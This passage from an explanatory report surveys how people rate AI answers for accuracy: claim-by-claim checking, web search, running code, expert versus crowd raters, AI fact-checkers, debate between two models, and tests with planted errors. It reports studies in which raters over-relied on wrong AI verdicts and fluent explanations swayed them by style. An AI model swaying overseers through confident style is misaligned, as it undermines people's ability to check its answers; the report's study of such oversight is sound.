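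A rater could list these claims and compare them with a reliable biography:

| Claim | Verdict |
|---|---|
| Marie Curie was the most inspiring scientist of her age | Opinion, can't be checked |
| Marie Curie was born in Warsaw | Supported |
| Marie Curie was born in 1867 | Supported |
| Marie and Pierre Curie discovered polonium and radium | Supported |
| Marie Curie was the first person to win two Nobel Prizes | Supported |
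| Both of Marie Curie's Nobel Prizes were in physics | Refuted, the 1911 prize was in chemistry |

Each claim names its subject, so another person could check it without reading the answer. That person would never see "without question" or the smooth sentence around the error. Any hedge on a particular claim should stay in the list. The list doesn't show what the answer leaves out, so someone has to judge completeness separately.

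*Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers* (2026) describes a project that works much like this. Three annotators read each answer, looked at possible evidence, and labeled its claims as supported, refuted or lacking enough information. They also recorded the passage behind each verdict and marked which words in refuted claims were wrong. The work cost about $7.50 per claim, so annotating the five checkable claims about Curie would cost about $37.50.

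Two other people relabeled 50 of the claims, and both matched the original verdicts on 94%. They worked from the passages that the first annotators had used, so the result shows only that people usually interpret the same passage the same way, which is easier than finding the right passage independently. No group in the project rated whole answers, so it doesn't measure the gain from splitting answers into claims. The closest evidence on style is still Bologna and colleagues' medical study, in which scoring single sentences seemed to reduce the effect of length.

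Small error rates add up in long answers. If a checker wrongly refutes 3% of true claims, an answer with 20 true claims has about a 46% chance of losing marks for a true claim. A second person should therefore review every claim the first checker refutes.

### Search, code, time and expertise

Web search lets raters check claims for which nobody has prepared evidence. In the largest recent experiment on this kind of work, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025, *Human-AI Complementarity*) recruited 475 people online to judge the accuracy of 1,918 sentences from answers by Google's Gemini, using web research. Individuals were right 75.1% of the time, and majority verdicts were right 80.6% of the time. In a later round with the same pool of people, individual accuracy was 82.7%. Practice probably helped, though weaker raters may also have dropped out. Everyone could search, so the experiment doesn't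 show how much searching added, and the paper doesn't break down the results by how confident the sentences sounded.

Raters can check code by running it. *BigCodeArena* (2025) presents a site where people compare two programs after running them. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) analyzed votes from 4,731 conversations on the site and found that running the code often didn't produce a clear winner. In 41% of the pairs of AI models, the votes were so evenly split that ranking the two reliably would take more than 300 judgments. The models may have been equally good, or voters may have disagreed about readability and design, which running a program doesn't settle. The analysis didn't measure how accurate the votes were or how much style affected them.

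Running code is also only as informative as the tests. Wen and colleagues' evaluators ran their own simple tests on programs and still accepted many that were wrong. Results from better tests may help more, but the recent evidence is again about AI reviewers. *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (2026) cites a study in which five of six reviewers rejected fewer acceptable programs when given official test results, and two of them judged every program correctly. In another study it cites, telling two AI judges that all tests had passed made no significant difference.

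There is little direct evidence on whether giving raters more time helps. It would presumably have helped the readers in Wen and colleagues' study, who had too little time to finish the passages. But extra time will help less if raters spend it rereading the answer instead of checking it. Researchers could test this by assigning time limits at random and recording whether raters opened a source.

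Specialists cost the most per hour but may need to look up less. *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report* (2026) compared crowd workers' median ratings of summaries with experts' ratings, using a measure on which 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. Agreement was .02 for coherence, .06 for relevance, −.35 for factual consistency and −.39 for fluency. The crowd's most common score was 4 on every criterion, while the experts' varied. This pattern could reflect a halo effect or careless reading by the crowd workers. The measure also falls when one group scores consistently lower than the other, so the negative figures don't necessarily mean that the crowd preferred worse summaries.

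Crowd workers can also be too generous. In *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (2025), they gave higher average scores than experts on 18 of 21 aspects of empathy. Both comparisons suggest that specialists apply criteria differently from non-specialists, but neither tested whether style was the reason.

### AI help: evidence or verdicts?

An AI fact-checker can do the searching for the rater, and may be more accurate than the rater. Jain and colleagues' version split a sentence into claims, searched the web, chose quotations, explained its reasoning and gave a verdict. It ran 50 times on each sentence, and its confidence was the share of valid runs that agreed with the most common verdict. Used alone, it judged 87.7% of the sentences correctly. *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?* also reports that, on long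 factual texts, AI annotators with checking tools matched known answers more often than human annotators did.

People were still more accurate than the AI when its confidence was low. On the 280 sentences where its confidence was 62% or lower, the human majority was right 71.3% of the time and the AI 60.5%. Using the human verdicts for those sentences and the AI's for the rest raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

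The researchers then tested whether the AI could help people with these difficult sentences. They divided raters from the same online pool into ten groups, nine of which saw different parts of the AI's work. Only the group that saw search results and quotations, but no reasoning or verdict, did significantly better than raters with no help (73.3% against 69.3%). The table shows why verdicts didn't help.

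| What raters saw | Accuracy when the AI was right | Accuracy when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No help | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results and quotations | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| The same, with reasoning and verdicts | 86% | Significantly lower than with no help |
| The same, with reasoning, verdicts and confidence | 84% | Significantly lower than with no help |

Raters who saw the AI's reasoning and verdict followed it too readily when it was wrong, despite several warnings that it might mislead them. This over-reliance cancelled out the benefit on sentences where the AI was right. A well-written explanation from an AI assistant can also persuade raters through its style. Quotations leave the decision to the rater, though the AI still chooses what to quote.

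Overall accuracy rose to 91.3% when more raters judged each sentence with the help of quotations and their majority verdicts were combined with the AI's verdicts. But by the later round, when the raters had more experience, quotations no longer improved accuracy on the difficult sentences, and showing the AI's full output with its verdict and confidence reduced it. A project that uses such an assistant should keep comparing its raters with an unassisted group.

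AI critiques can also help people notice more by pointing out possible errors. In *Fine-Grained Detection of Context-Grounded Hallucinations Using LLMs* (2025), an AI listed suspected errors in summaries, and people decided which were real. The number of recorded errors rose from 1,627 to 2,131. Of 500 summaries that an earlier project had labeled consistent with their sources, 128 turned out to contain errors. The researchers had told the AI to suggest too many errors rather than too few, so the reviewers may have accepted some false ones. Two annotators agreed on 88% of the 150 examples they both reviewed, but the same suggestions could have misled them both. CriticGPT was the best-known system of this kind before 2025. In Jain and colleagues' summary of its results, it did better than individual people, but adding a person to the AI brought no gain.

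### Debate before a human judge

In a debate, two AI models argue for opposite answers and a person decides between them. Researchers hope each model will expose the other's errors. Earlier experiments had mixed results, and debate helped most reliably when the debaters could read a text that the judge couldn't.

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested debates about little-known scientific and technological developments, such as mirror life. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 each defended one of two statements in three turns of up to 100 words. People chose a statement before and after reading the debate, and their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. In a comparison group, a single AI argued for one statement and answered the judge's questions. Accuracy in that group didn't change significantly (51.3% before, 48.8%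 after).

This is encouraging but weaker than it looks. The debate group started below chance, partly because the researchers chose participants so that about half held a false belief about the topic. The percentages imply about 92 people in the debate group and 80 in the other. With groups that small, the difference between their final scores could easily be due to chance, and 57.6% isn't reliably better than guessing. Accuracy was higher, at 65.3%, when several judges read a debate and the researchers combined their answers in a weighted vote.

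Jain and colleagues also tried a debate, in which raters saw two complete AI reports with opposite verdicts. The debate caused no over-reliance but didn't improve accuracy, and raters did significantly better with quotations alone. Raters could search the web, so they may have learned little from the debate that they couldn't find themselves. Debate may be more useful when raters have no good way to check a claim.

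Debate may have an advantage over a single AI advisor. Two copies of the same model probably write in similar styles, so style should favor neither debater much, whereas a single advisor has no opponent to offset its fluency. However, neither experiment varied how assertive the debaters sounded.

### Testing a method with planted errors

An organization can test whether evidence makes its own raters less dependent on style. It should start with answers that specialists have confirmed and copy each one with one important fact changed. It then writes an assertive and a cautious version of both the right and the wrong answer, keeping the length, formatting and other claims the same. Each rater sees one randomly chosen version of an answer and is randomly assigned either the old rating method or the new one.

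A hedge can weaken a claim, so the question on the form should be about the fact itself, such as whether the year is correct. Otherwise, a rater might reasonably accept "possibly 1959" and reject "certainly 1959".

AI can write the versions with planted errors. In *Can We Trust the Judges?* (2026), experts compared pairs of answers with planted errors, one by an AI system and one by a human expert, and rated 85% of the pairs as ties. Someone should still check that each planted error is actually wrong and that the rest of the answer is right.

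Suppose raters using the old form accept 70% of assertive wrong answers and 50% of cautious wrong answers. The organization then puts a source next to the answer for some raters and behind a link for others. Raters who find the error reject the answer, and those who miss it decide as they did before. When the source is next to the answer, 60% of raters find the error, whatever the tone. When it is behind a link, 60% find the error in cautious answers but only 40% find it in assertive ones, because fewer raters click the link when the answer is assertive.

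| Method | False acceptance, assertive | False acceptance, cautious | Average | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old form | 70% | 50% | 60% | 20 points |
| Source next to the answer | 28% | 20% | 24% | 8 points |
| Source behind a link | 42% | 20% | 31% | 22 points |

Both new methods greatly reduce how often raters accept wrong answers. But with the link, the gap in this error between assertive and cautious answers is slightly larger than before, which measuring accuracy alone would not show. Recording which raters clicked the link would help explain the increase.

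The organization should also count how often raters reject the right answers. Evidence can reduce one kind of mistake while increasing the other, as the reference summaries did for the AI judge.

The test needs many judgments because it compares one gap with another. With 400 judgments of each wrong version under each method, the 12-point drop in the gap, from 20 points to 8, would have a margin of error of about 9 points. With 100 judgments, the margin would be about 18 points, too wide to distinguish the drop from no change. The real margins would be somewhat wider because judgments by the same rater or of the same answer tend to be similar.
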